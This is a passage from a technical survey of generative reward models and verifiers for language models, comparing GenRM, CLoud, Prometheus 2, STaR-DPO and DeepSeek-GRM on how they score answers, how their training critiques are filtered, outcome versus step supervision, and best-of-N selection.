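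In all these designs, the critique matters in training mainly for its effect on the score. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the critiques of CLoud and Critic-RM a by-product of the reward for this reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to supervise the critique directly. They work with models that choose between two answers and learn by reinforcement, where a lucky choice can reinforce a bad critique. Of their 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 come with human critiques. From these, a helper model learns to list the points that a good critique should cover and to mark each one as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's score is

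2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique with three matched, one missing and one incorrect gets 6/9, or 0.67. This adds to the reward only when the final choice is also right.

On all seven benchmarks in the study, EnGRICH outperformed training on verdicts alone. For the other 48,000 pairs, though, the helper model has to come up with the points itself, with only the preference label to correct it.

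## How does GenRM turn a verdict into a probability?

GenRM's score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next token after the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" It has no separate output layer for scores.

### The direct version

Zhang and colleagues start with a version that writes no critique. They fine-tune a language model on problems with solutions, each followed by the question and the right one-word reply. Half the solutions are correct. For a problem x, a solution y and the question I, the score is

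r_Direct(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

The loss is the same −log p that CLoud uses for its critiques, here applied to the single word "Yes" or "No".

This is close to what a discriminative verifier does. A language model first computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. When "Yes" and "No" take up nearly all the probability, the conversion reduces to

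p(Yes) ≈ σ(z_Yes − z_No)

where z is a logit and σ is the same function as in CLoud's loss. The discriminative verifier in the same study applies σ to the logit of one special token, and learns from the same kind of right-or-wrong labels. The direct version performed about as well as this verifier or slightly better, so most of GenRM's advantage comes from the critique.

Fine-tuning also teaches the model to reply with one of the two words. Judges without such training often begin with something else. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges choosing between two answers opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. In those cases, forcing a verdict from the first token mostly selected the answer that came first in the prompt.

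If some probability still goes to other words, a developer can leave them out of the calculation:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the verifier assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.15 to "No" and 0.25 to everything else, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this ratio as its main baseline for methods that need access only to a judge's output. Developers also use a verifier's confidence to train other models. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes using it as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the verifier sees a reference answer.

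### Writing a critique first

GenRM-CoT receives the instruction "Let's verify step by step", written I_CoT below. It writes a critique v and then answers the question:

v ~ p(· | x, y, I_CoT)

r_CoT(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v, I)

In training, the target text consists of the critique, the question and the verdict. The loss is the sum over all these tokens, so the final "Yes" or "No" counts no more than any other token. The model therefore also learns to imitate the critique's marks for individual steps. But for the maths problems, nobody compared those marks with step labels, so if the training critiques mark the wrong step as incorrect, the model can learn to do the same.

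Writing a critique tends to make a judge's probability distribution over verdicts much narrower. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, prompted judges to give scores from 1 to 9 and measured how each judge spread its probability over the nine scores. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, the standard deviation, rescaled so that scores run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. This narrowing can reduce accuracy. Using the average of its score distribution, Prometheus 2 7B picked the better answer 75.2% of the time without an explanation and 64.6% with one. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a smaller judge committing to one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty.

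These judges had no training of GenRM's kind, and Prometheus 2 had learned a five-point scale. Still, the finding helps explain why GenRM does better with several critiques. A single critique may catch an error or miss it, and the score that follows will probably be close to 0 or 1 either way. Averaging over K critiques brings some of the doubt back:

r(x, y) = (1/K) × [p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v₁, I) + … + p(Yes | x, y, I_CoT, v_K, I)]

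Suppose K is 4 and a wrong solution scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.03. Three critiques find the error and one misses it, and the average is 0.25. A correct solution to the same problem might score 0.97, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.98, which average 0.75, so the verifier selects the correct one. If the verifier drew only one of the four critiques for each solution, it would select the wrong solution in one case out of sixteen, when it drew the 0.90 and the 0.10.

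In practice, averaging probabilities differs little from taking a majority vote. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) found that counting the "Yes" verdicts also works well. In the example above, one "Yes" out of four gives the same 0.25.

On GSM8K, using more critiques improved selection for verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. Averaging over two to four critiques was enough to beat a single critique written by always taking the most probable next token.

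### Learning to solve problems as well

GenRM's output is ordinary text, so the same model can also learn to write solutions. Zhang and colleagues train it on both tasks with a joint loss:

L_GenRM = L_verify + λ × L_solve

L_verify is the loss on the verification data, and L_solve is the loss on generating correct solutions from the problem alone. The weight λ was 1/4 for GSM8K.

Adding the solutions improved verification on every task, both with and without critiques. Intermediate weights on the solutions worked best, and too large a weight made verification worse. A model trained on both tasks was also more likely to write at least one correct solution in N attempts than a model trained only on solutions. This improvement was larger on two simple word tasks, where the training critiques contained no errors, than on GSM8K.

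Learning to solve problems may help GenRM because its critiques often give the result that each step should have reached, and the verifier has to work out that result itself.

Zhang and colleagues argue that CLoud can't combine the two tasks in this way because its scores come from a separate layer. That seems too strong, since CLoud keeps its language layer and could in principle learn to write solutions with it.

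### Where the training critiques came from

For the maths verifiers, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the critiques:

1. It wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 GSM8K training problems. The researchers sampled up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem.
2. The researchers asked it to grade each solution step by step as a maths teacher would. The prompt included another solution that reached the right final answer, labelled "Expected Answer", to help it find any faulty step.
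3. They kept a critique only if its final verdict matched the result from an automatic answer checker.
4. They used a solution's critiques only if more than half of them agreed with the checker.

The last rule deals with unreliable labels. An answer checker sometimes rejects a correct answer, and some solutions reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, so the label may be wrong when most critiques contradict it.

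Gemini gets a reference solution because filtering critiques by verdict is a weak test. There are only two possible verdicts, so a guess will pass half the time. The reference gives Gemini a better chance of finding the actual error before the filter is applied. Gemini still has to reach the verdict itself, whereas GPT-4 was given the winner before it wrote Prometheus 2's comparisons. But the filter checks only the verdict, so some unsound critiques survive.

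Zhang and colleagues removed the reference from the verifier's training inputs because it would not be available when the verifier was used. The verifier still learned the format of the critiques, and often writes its own "Expected Answer". For example, it calculates the $16 itself when it corrects the price of Tim's streaming bundle.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the reference helps by training 7B verifiers on critiques written with and without one. Choosing among 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem, the verifier trained on critiques written with references picked a correct solution for 91.7% of problems, compared with 87.8% for the verifier trained without them. That is about 50 more problems in a test set of 1,300, or nearly a third fewer failures.

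The researchers also trained verifiers on one, two or four critiques of each solution, and both selection and accuracy improved with more critiques. They suspect that different critiques of one solution contain different mistakes, so a model that sees several is less likely to learn any particular mistake.

### Results from 2024

Zhang and colleagues compared GenRM with four other ways of choosing an answer:

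- **A discriminative verifier**, trained on correct and incorrect solutions.
- **LLM-as-a-Judge**, a prompted model that wrote 32 critiques of each solution and took the majority verdict. For the maths tasks this was Gemini 1.0 Pro.
- **A DPO verifier.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to give preferred texts a higher probability than rejected ones. Here the preferred texts were correct solutions, and the probability of a solution served as its score.
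- **Self-consistency** in its original sense, which uses no verifier and picks the most common final answer.

All the verifiers chose from the same sets of solutions. The table shows how often the generator was right with a single answer, and how often GenRM's choice was right.

| Task | Verifier | Answers per problem | Single answer | GenRM's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two word tasks | Gemma 2B | 32 | 5.0% | 45.3% |
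| GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 73.0% | 93.4% |
| MATH | Gemma 2 9B, trained on GSM8K | 32 | 28.0% | 44.6% |

The test used 500 high-school competition problems from MATH. The verifier was trained only on grade-school problems, yet the answers it chose were correct on 83 more problems than single answers were. A later version of the paper adds university-level abstract algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark, where the score rose from 37.9% to 53.5%.

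These gains come partly from GenRM and partly from having many answers to choose from, which helps even with a mediocre verifier. The comparison with the discriminative verifier isolates GenRM's contribution better. On MATH, GenRM needed about five solutions to match the discriminative verifier's result with 32, or 6.4 times fewer. It needed only 1.5 times fewer on the word tasks and 1.2 times fewer on GSM8K.

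GenRM also beat a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had written its training critiques. Gemini had reference solutions when writing the critiques but not when judging, which may explain why much smaller models did better.

Generating fewer solutions can still take more computation, because each solution needs many critiques. Singhi and colleagues count a solution as one unit of computation and a critique as two, since they allow critiques to be twice as long. By that measure, five solutions with 32 critiques each take 5 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 325 units, while 32 solutions without critiques take 32.

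Singhi and colleagues then trained an 8B Llama model in a similar way, with critiques from GPT-4o, and compared it with self-consistency on MATH. The verifier did better with the same number of solutions. But when they included the computation used to write the critiques, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match self-consistency, and 128 times as much to improve on self-consistency's best result by 3.8%.

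### The word tasks

The two word tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically, show what GenRM can do with flawless training critiques. The verifiers were trained on lists of two to four words and tested on longer ones.

A short program generated the critiques for these tasks. If the task is to decide whether "apple, courage, cell" is in alphabetical order, the critique checks whether the list contains the original words (yes), whether "apple" and "courage" are in order (yes), and whether "courage" and "cell" are in order (no), then gives the verdict "No". Every line is true, so a verifier that imitates these critiques learns correct checks as well as correct verdicts.

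With this training, GenRM came close to a perfect verifier, which always picks a correct answer if there is one. So its 45.3% is low mainly because the generator often wrote no correct answer in 32 attempts. This standard is harder to reach with GSM8K critiques because no simple program can check each step of a solution written in words.

### What the chosen examples show

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the selected solution was correct and how often the verifier classified a single solution correctly. Both measures apply to whole answers. The evidence that GenRM can find a particular error comes from examples the researchers chose to include in the paper.

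The most striking example is Tim's cable bill, where GenRM's score was 0.0015 and the discriminative verifier's was 0.999. It shows that GenRM can find a subtle error that a discriminative verifier misses, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

The paper's full version prints fifteen critiques of maths solutions, and all fifteen reach the right verdict. Twelve reject a wrong solution, but at least three of those put the error in the wrong place:

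- **Carol's song.** Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of the time went on editing. The solution correctly gets a total of 7.5 hours, then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours. GenRM marks the correct total as wrong, recalculates it and gets 7.5 hours again. It then also rejects the faulty division. The main text of the paper prints only this second criticism.
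- **Jim's age.** John, now 28, was twice Jim's age 20 years ago. The solution calls Jim's age at that time x, then subtracts another 20 years from it. GenRM marks this step and the three after it as correct, and blames only the last step. It rejects the solution because it solves the problem again by another route and gets 24 instead of 44.
- **The square root of 53.** The solution rewrites √53 as √(49 + 4), which is true, and then as √49 + √4, which is false. GenRM blames the first step, on the grounds that √53 "is a prime number".

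The problem about Jim's age shows that GenRM can correctly judge a solution wrong without finding the error, by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers. This works well for choosing among solutions but gives little help to someone who wants to repair one. GenRM's average score for this solution was 0.0000, which doesn't show that it failed to locate the error.

The twelve examples are not a random sample, so three out of twelve is not an error rate. To measure one, researchers would need solutions with the first faulty step marked. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses such data and separates three kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong solution, rejecting a correct one, and rejecting a wrong one for the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues use measures that count the third kind as a success. They suggest process-level supervision and reinforcement learning as future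 work, and later researchers have trained generative verifiers on step labels.

### The other "Generative Reward Models" of 2024

Mahan and colleagues also use the probability of a verdict token, which is "A" or "B" because their model compares two answers. The method adapts STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning:

1. Split a set of labelled answer pairs into three parts.
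2. Have the model write critiques and verdicts for the first part.
3. Compare the verdicts with the labels, and train the model on the results.
4. Repeat with the updated model and the next part.

Mahan and colleagues tried two methods for the third step. One, STaR-SFT, trains the model on the critiques that led to the right verdict and discards the rest. On general instruction-following data, its verdicts matched the labels on 67.4% of pairs, no more than the Llama model's did before this training.

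STaR-DPO also learns from the failures. It matches a critique that led to the right verdict (w) with one that led to the wrong verdict (l), and applies the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(w) / p_ref(w)) − log(p(l) / p_ref(l))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a critique and its verdict, p_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is a constant set to 1. If the two models give the same probabilities, the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to 0.22. This version reached 73.9% on the same data, about the same as the discriminative models.

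The main advantage appeared on data unlike the training set. Mahan and colleagues trained models on UltraInteract, a collection of maths, coding and logic problems, and tested them on the Reasoning category of RewardBench.

| Model | UltraInteract, held-out pairs | RewardBench, Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no training | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | about 94% | below 50% |
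| Verdict only, no critique | about 94% | 70.8% |
| STaR-DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The Bradley-Terry model was among the best on familiar data but scored below chance on RewardBench, probably because it had learned features of UltraInteract that pointed to the wrong answer elsewhere. STaR-DPO was about four points less accurate on familiar data but far more accurate on the new pairs. On RewardBench's non-reasoning categories, it scored 75.0%, slightly below the untrained judge's 78.0%.

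As with GenRM, averaging over critiques helped. A majority vote over 32 of them added 4.6 points on UltraInteract and 4.9 on RewardBench.

Mahan and colleagues also trained a model on critiques written by another model that had been given the winner. The trained model matched STaR-DPO on data similar to its training data but fell below the untrained judge on RewardBench. They suspect that the critiques were too unlike what the trained model would write, the same mismatch that Ankner and colleagues suggested for CLoud. Critiques from GPT-4 caused a similar problem at first. A model trained on them scored 69.6% on RewardBench, and two more rounds of training on its own critiques raised its score to 78.3%.

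GenRM doesn't fully fit this pattern. It learned from critiques that another model wrote with the help of a reference solution, yet it still transferred well from GSM8K to MATH, possibly because a reference solution helps the critic find a real error, whereas the name of the winner only indicates which side to argue for. Neither study tested this explanation.

Mahan and colleagues' method needs no reference solutions, so it is easier to use where none exist. But when there are two answers to choose between, a critique with worthless reasoning still has the right verdict half the time, and STaR-DPO then treats it as a good example. Zhang and colleagues used reference solutions to reduce this problem.

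## Why are these models trained on outcomes and not on steps?

The three models of 2024 got their labels from different places, but in each case the label covers the whole answer.

| Model | Source of the verdict label | Writer of the training critiques | Check on the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 | The grade that the researchers asked GPT-4 to write a response for. In a pair, the response with the higher grade wins. | GPT-4 | Five people reviewed 200 comparisons, mainly for consistency with the verdict and fit to the criterion |
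| CLoud | The choice of Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct between two answers | The same 405B model, then CLoud itself | None |
| GenRM, for maths | An automatic check of the final answer | Gemini 1.0 Pro, with a reference solution in view | The verdict had to match the answer checker |

GenRM's maths critiques go through a solution step by step, but Zhang and colleagues checked only the final verdict during training. Process supervision would have required a label for each step and a comparison of the critique's marks with those labels, whereas they had only one label per solution. They criticise CLoud for having no filter, and expect this to produce poor critiques on reasoning tasks.

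### The cost of a label

Outcome labels take little work to produce because one known answer is enough to label any number of solutions to a problem. GSM8K's training problems come with final answers, so a program could mark up to 32 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems, or as many as 230,000 in total, without anyone reading them. Labelling each pair for CLoud took one request to the 405B model. Prometheus 2's grades needed no extra labelling, since the researchers set them in advance.

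Step labels take far more work than outcome labels because someone has to follow the reasoning and decide where it fails. The best-known collection is PRM800K, which accompanied *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) and contains about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to MATH problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, notes that the annotators needed detailed instructions and elaborate procedures, and that the prohibitive cost has pushed other researchers towards automatic labels.

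Human checking also costs more as models improve, because fewer people can check the models' work. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for training GenRM on critiques written by a model.

### Step labels from rollouts

The usual automatic method judges a step by what happens after it. A language model takes the solution up to step t and finishes it k times. These completions are called rollouts, and the method is called Monte Carlo estimation. *SCAN* (2025), a paper about reducing the noise in such labels, describes the estimate, which amounts to:

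c_t = (number of completions that reach the correct final answer) / k

A soft label is c_t itself. A hard label marks the step as correct if c_t is above 0, meaning at least one completion succeeded. With eight completions per step, labelling all five steps of Tim's solution takes 40 completions, without a human reader.

The estimate measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is right. Suppose a model continues from step 3 of Tim's solution, which prices the bundle at $8, and corrects the mistake in 10% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the hard label for this wrong step would be "correct" more often than not.

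A correct step can also be labeled "incorrect" when the problem is hard. If the model succeeds in only 10% of its attempts from a correct step, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the step is mislabeled. *SCAN* attributes such errors mainly to the limits of the model that writes the completions.

The Qwen team measured the effect by training discriminative process reward models, which score each step, on step labels from different sources. They tested each model on Best-of-8 selection, where it chose among eight answers to each problem in seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench, where it had to identify the first wrong step or conclude that every step was correct. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on correct ones.

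| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, from the public Math-Shepherd dataset | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, from the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, from PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Training on human labels gave the best error location from the fewest examples, but its advantage depended on how hard the problems were. On GSM8K, the model trained on the team's own rollouts found the first error in 62% of the faulty solutions, compared with 53% for the model trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, which has olympiad-level problems, the rollout-trained model found it in 12% and the model trained on human labels in 30%. This fits the explanation that rollouts become unreliable when the problems are too hard for the model completing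 them.

The team also cleaned the automatic labels by keeping only the solutions where the rollouts and the prompted judge put the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

### One score is often enough

The best-of-8 results give little reason to pay for human step labels. The four models in the table score within two points of one another, and the one trained on human labels comes third. None does better than taking the most common final answer among the eight, which scores 66.2%.

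Selecting the best answer requires only one score per answer, so the Qwen team had to multiply each solution's step scores together before ranking the solutions. They also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which they interpret as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome.

Reinforcement learning can also work with a single score. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* treats the whole response as one action. For a response y to a prompt x with reward r, the update to the model follows

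r × ∇ log p(y | x)

where ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in the weights that would make the response more likely. The same r multiplies the contribution of every token, so a high reward reinforces the faulty steps of a response along with the sound ones.

Many answers have no steps to label. If a response explains photosynthesis in terms too technical for a middle school student, for example, the fault runs through the whole text. A program could split an essay or a chat reply at blank lines, as the Qwen team did with maths solutions, but annotators would still need to agree on what makes one paragraph wrong by itself. Asking them for a grade or a preference is much easier.

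### What the loss teaches

GenRM learns to imitate Gemini's critiques along with the correct verdicts, so it gets a lot of training on steps, but the accuracy of that training is unknown. For a 200-token critique, 200 terms of the loss are for Gemini's wording and one is for the verdict. Prometheus 2 and CLoud also learn to write critiques purely by imitation.

Imitation works well if the teacher is usually right, so much depends on how many bad critiques get into the training data.

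### What a verdict filter lets through

Filtering critiques by their verdicts can miss bad reasoning. Suppose a teacher writes 100 critiques. In 40 of them, the reasoning is sound and the verdict is right. In the other 60, the reasoning is worthless and the teacher guesses "Yes" or "No", so about 30 of the verdicts are right by luck. The filter keeps those 30 critiques along with the 40 sound ones.

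The filter keeps 70 critiques, 40 sound and 30 unsound. This raises the share of sound critiques from 40% to 57%, but 43% of the critiques a model then trains on are still unsound.

GenRM's second rule keeps a solution only if more than half of its critiques agree with the answer checker. This rule might not help much here. On average, 70% of the critiques agree, so most solutions could pass.

A better teacher makes more difference. If 80 of the 100 critiques were sound, 90 would pass and only 11% of those would be unsound. This is why showing Gemini a reference solution helped. A verdict with more options also filters more strictly. If the verdict were a grade from 1 to 5, only 12 of the 60 guesses would be right, and 23% of the surviving critiques would be unsound.

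In the example, critiques with bad reasoning do no better than chance, but some actually do much better. In the problem about Jim's age, GenRM marked the wrong step as the error but still correctly rejected the solution, because it had solved the problem another way. A filter that checks only the verdict would keep every critique of this kind.

### DeepSeek-GRM and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the evaluator can learn from critiques it writes itself instead of copying a teacher's. Training reinforces the critiques that receive a reward, but in most of these methods the reward depends only on the verdict.

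DeepSeek-GRM, the 2025 model from Liu, Wang and colleagues, is a clear example. It takes a question with one or more responses and writes three things:

1. principles, which are criteria that it chooses to suit the question and the responses
2. a critique of the responses based on those principles
3. a whole-number score for each response, normally from 1 to 10

The reward for this output is

- +1 if the best response, according to the label, scores higher than every other response
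- +1 if there is only one response and its score equals the label
- −1 otherwise

If the first of three responses is the best, the model gets a reward of +1 for scores of 7, 4 and 5. It gets −1 for scores of 7, 7 and 5, because the best response is only tied for first place. The principles and the critique aren't rewarded separately, so the model gets the full reward even for a poor critique if it leads to the right ranking.

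In an earlier stage of training, the researchers applied the same test to judgements written by a language model. They discarded those with the wrong verdict and fine-tuned DeepSeek-GRM on the rest. They also discarded questions that the model got right on every attempt, because these were too easy. To get usable examples for hard questions, they had the model make one further attempt at each question with the best response named in the prompt. The critiques from these hinted attempts sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Any method that gives the critic the verdict first carries this risk, including the one used for Prometheus 2's comparisons.

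Liu, Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM with other evaluators built on the same 27B Gemma 2 model. The average in the table covers four sets of results, including PPE Correctness, which consists of tasks with verifiable answers.

| Evaluator | Average | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 67.8 | 58.8 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| CLoud, rebuilt | 68.7 | 62.4 |
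| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements with a meta reward model | 72.8 | 63.2 |

With one judgement, DeepSeek-GRM had the best average of the four designs. Its principles contributed to this, since removing them lowered the average from 69.9 to 67.5. Sampling eight judgements instead of one added 2.7 points for DeepSeek-GRM but only 0.3 for CLoud, whose scores barely changed even when its critiques changed a lot.

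On the tasks with verifiable answers, however, a Bradley-Terry model that wrote no critiques scored much higher. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that such a model picks up hidden features of the responses, while a generative model needs stronger reasoning to examine them thoroughly. These tasks matter most for a verifier, and the results show that reinforcing correct verdicts did not produce a particularly good checker of answers.

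The meta reward model in the last row is a discriminative model that scores each of the 32 judgements, and only the better half count. It is also trained on outcomes, because its training labels depend only on whether the scores in a judgement ranked the responses correctly. The paper nonetheless describes it as identifying whether the principles and critique are correct.

The paper also mentions that DeepSeek-GRM could serve as a process reward model, but the researchers had barely explored this. Their evidence is its accuracy on the Reasoning category of RewardBench, where it judges whole solutions.

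A few later methods examine the critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* includes a prompt for comparing a critique with a human one. It calculates precision, the share of the critique's points that match the human ones, and recall, the share of the human points that the critique covers. If three of a critique's four points match, and the human critique has five points, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and the combined F1 score is 0.67. EnGRICH's score for critiques is similar. Both methods need human critiques, but neither requires a label for every step.

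### Checking only the final line

A verifier that supplies rewards for training another model may not use the reasoning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* describes a 7B verifier that receives the question, a reference answer written by an expert and the last line of the response. It outputs 1 if the response matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and it writes no critique.

Training the 7B verifier required no human annotation of responses. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B generated four responses to each of 40,000 questions, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged every response. The researchers then fine-tuned the verifier on these 160,000 judgements.

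They built it because simple rules can't check many answers. By their count, only 60.3% of the maths problems in their data had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, compared with 45.4% of questions from many subjects. Language models could judge answers fairly easily when given a reference answer. Judgements by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.86 in maths and 0.88 in the other subjects.

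The paper argues that judging without a reference is much harder, because it is as difficult as finding the first mistake. A developer with a reference can avoid that difficulty and the associated annotation. But the verifier then can't detect bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, as in the version of Tim's solution where a second mistake leads back to $34.

### Are step labels worth the cost?

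In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome supervision with process supervision on grade-school maths problems. Outcome supervision alone led to about the same rate of wrong final answers as process supervision, with less labelling. But to get the reasoning steps right as well, they needed process supervision or a reward model that imitated it.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* found a clearer advantage for process supervision on the harder MATH problems. The researchers trained small reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, with labels of three kinds:

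- judgements of each step by a large process reward model
- judgements of the whole solution by the same large model
- an automatic check of the final answer

They then had each reward model choose among 500 solutions. Training on step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Training on the large model's verdicts on whole solutions worked noticeably better than training on final-answer checks, which accept solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The researchers warn that MATH may exaggerate this weakness, and they consider the large model's verdicts the fairer comparison with step labels.

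This result seems to conflict with the Qwen team's, in which human step labels gave no advantage in selection. But the Qwen models chose among only eight solutions, where even perfect selection would have scored 74.7%, about eight points more than choosing the most common answer. With 500 solutions, there are more chances for a weak verifier to overrate a wrong one.

Theorists have asked whether outcome labels simply contain too little information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study data in which each sequence of steps has only a total reward. Their method finds a reward for each step such that the rewards add up to the known totals, then uses these as if they were step labels. They prove that, with high probability, the error in estimating the average total reward of a new policy (a way of choosing steps) is at most a constant times

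H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps and n is the number of labelled sequences. C measures how poorly the data cover the steps that the new policy takes, |R| is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same guarantee. This growth is polynomial, though many researchers had feared it would be exponential.

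Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision works better in practice, the reason is probably a weakness in the algorithms that learn from outcomes. However, their guarantee covers total rewards but not the reward for each step. A model that assigned the whole reward to the last step could get every total right without showing where a solution went wrong.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems, finds that a verifier trained only on outcomes needs about n / ln n times as many examples as one trained on step labels, because it has to infer which of the n steps failed. That is 6.7 times as many for solutions of 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100 steps. The two results are compatible, since this ratio is well within a polynomial factor.

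Outcome supervision can be cheaper even though it needs more examples. Labelling every step of a 20-step solution takes 20 labels, while outcome supervision needs 6.7 solutions with one label each. If both kinds of label cost the same, outcome supervision would cost about a third as much. When a program can check the final answer, outcome labels cost almost nothing.

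## How well do they pick the best of many answers?

Best-of-N selection needs only one score per answer, so outcome training should suit it better than any other task. CLoud and GenRM both beat discriminative models at it in their developers' own tests. But *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compared CLoud and Prometheus 2 with newer evaluators on the same answers, and both ranked near the bottom.

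The researchers had three language models write 64 answers to each problem in seven benchmarks, which made 4,680 sets of answers. Five of the benchmarks cover maths, one covers programming and one covers graduate-level science. Each evaluator scored the answers, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring answer in each set was right. The table gives the average accuracy over the 21 combinations of language model and benchmark. With only one answer per problem, the average was 38.2%.

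| Evaluator | What it judges | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | Whole answer | 41.7% | 39.7% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Whole answer | 41.9% | 40.8% |
| CLoud 8B | Whole answer | 43.8% | 42.5% |
| Skywork 27B, discriminative | Whole answer | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | Whole answer | 45.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, discriminative | Each step | 48.2% | 50.6% |
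| 32B reasoning model, prompted | Whole answer | 51.1% | not tested |
| 32B reasoning model, prompted | Each step | 50.3% | not tested |
| 32B reasoning model, prompted | Both | 52.0% | not tested |

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, in which it checks its work and backtracks, before it answers. The reasoning model in the table is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had no training as an evaluator. It chose among only eight answers because its judgements take so much computation.

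Prometheus 2 and CLoud did worse when choosing from 64 answers than from eight, although a larger set is more likely to contain a correct answer. With 64 answers, Prometheus 2 7B was only 1.5 points better than no selection.

### Why more answers can lead to a worse choice

The researchers explain the decline as over-optimisation. They write an evaluator's score for an answer x as

E(x) = u(x) + δ(x)

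where u(x) is the true quality of the answer and δ(x) is the evaluator's error. Picking the highest score favours good answers, but it also favours answers that the evaluator overrates. The more answers there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a very large error in its favour.

Suppose that 40% of the answers to a problem are correct, and that the verifier overrates 2% of the wrong answers, scoring them above every correct one. It scores the other wrong answers below every correct one. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers raises accuracy from 40% to 89%. With 64 answers, there is a 54% chance that at least one is overrated, so accuracy falls to 46%.

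The measured declines are much smaller, at one to two points, and they also occur without outcome training. One process reward model, an 8B model from the RLHFlow project, fell from 39.4% with eight answers to 35.5% with 64, which is worse than no selection. A 7B model trained on the human step labels of PRM800K fell from 45.1% to 44.6%. Skywork 27B, which judges whole answers, improved slightly. The decline therefore seems to depend on how accurately a verifier judges the answers it is given, regardless of the kind of label it learned from.

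### Does outcome training explain the low scores?

The table can't settle this, because the evaluators differ in many other ways. CLoud uses Llama 3, and Prometheus 2 uses Mistral and Mixtral. These base models are all older than the Qwen2.5 models, and most are smaller than the leading evaluators. The researchers also left out GenRM, the only one of the three 2024 models trained specifically to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

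Whole-number grades also handicap Prometheus 2, because many of the 64 answers must share a grade. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers broke ties. Choosing at random among tied answers would bring the result closer to that of generating only one answer.

Other results in the study suggest that reasoning ability matters more than training as a judge. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had no judge training, beat both Prometheus 2 models and CLoud. The 32B reasoning model beat it by five points with less than half the parameters. A 7B reasoning model reached 48.7% when choosing among eight answers, compared with 43.8% for CLoud 8B. All of these models judged whole answers, so that method can work well for selection.

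Judging each step separately did not improve on judging the whole answer. The answers averaged about ten steps, so step judging took about ten critiques per answer, yet the 32B model scored 0.8 points lower with it. That gap is too small to show which method is better. When the researchers repeated the experiment with this model, they calculated a 96% confidence interval of about four points either side of its score. The interval for the gap between two evaluators is probably narrower, since both choose from the same answers, but the paper doesn't report one.

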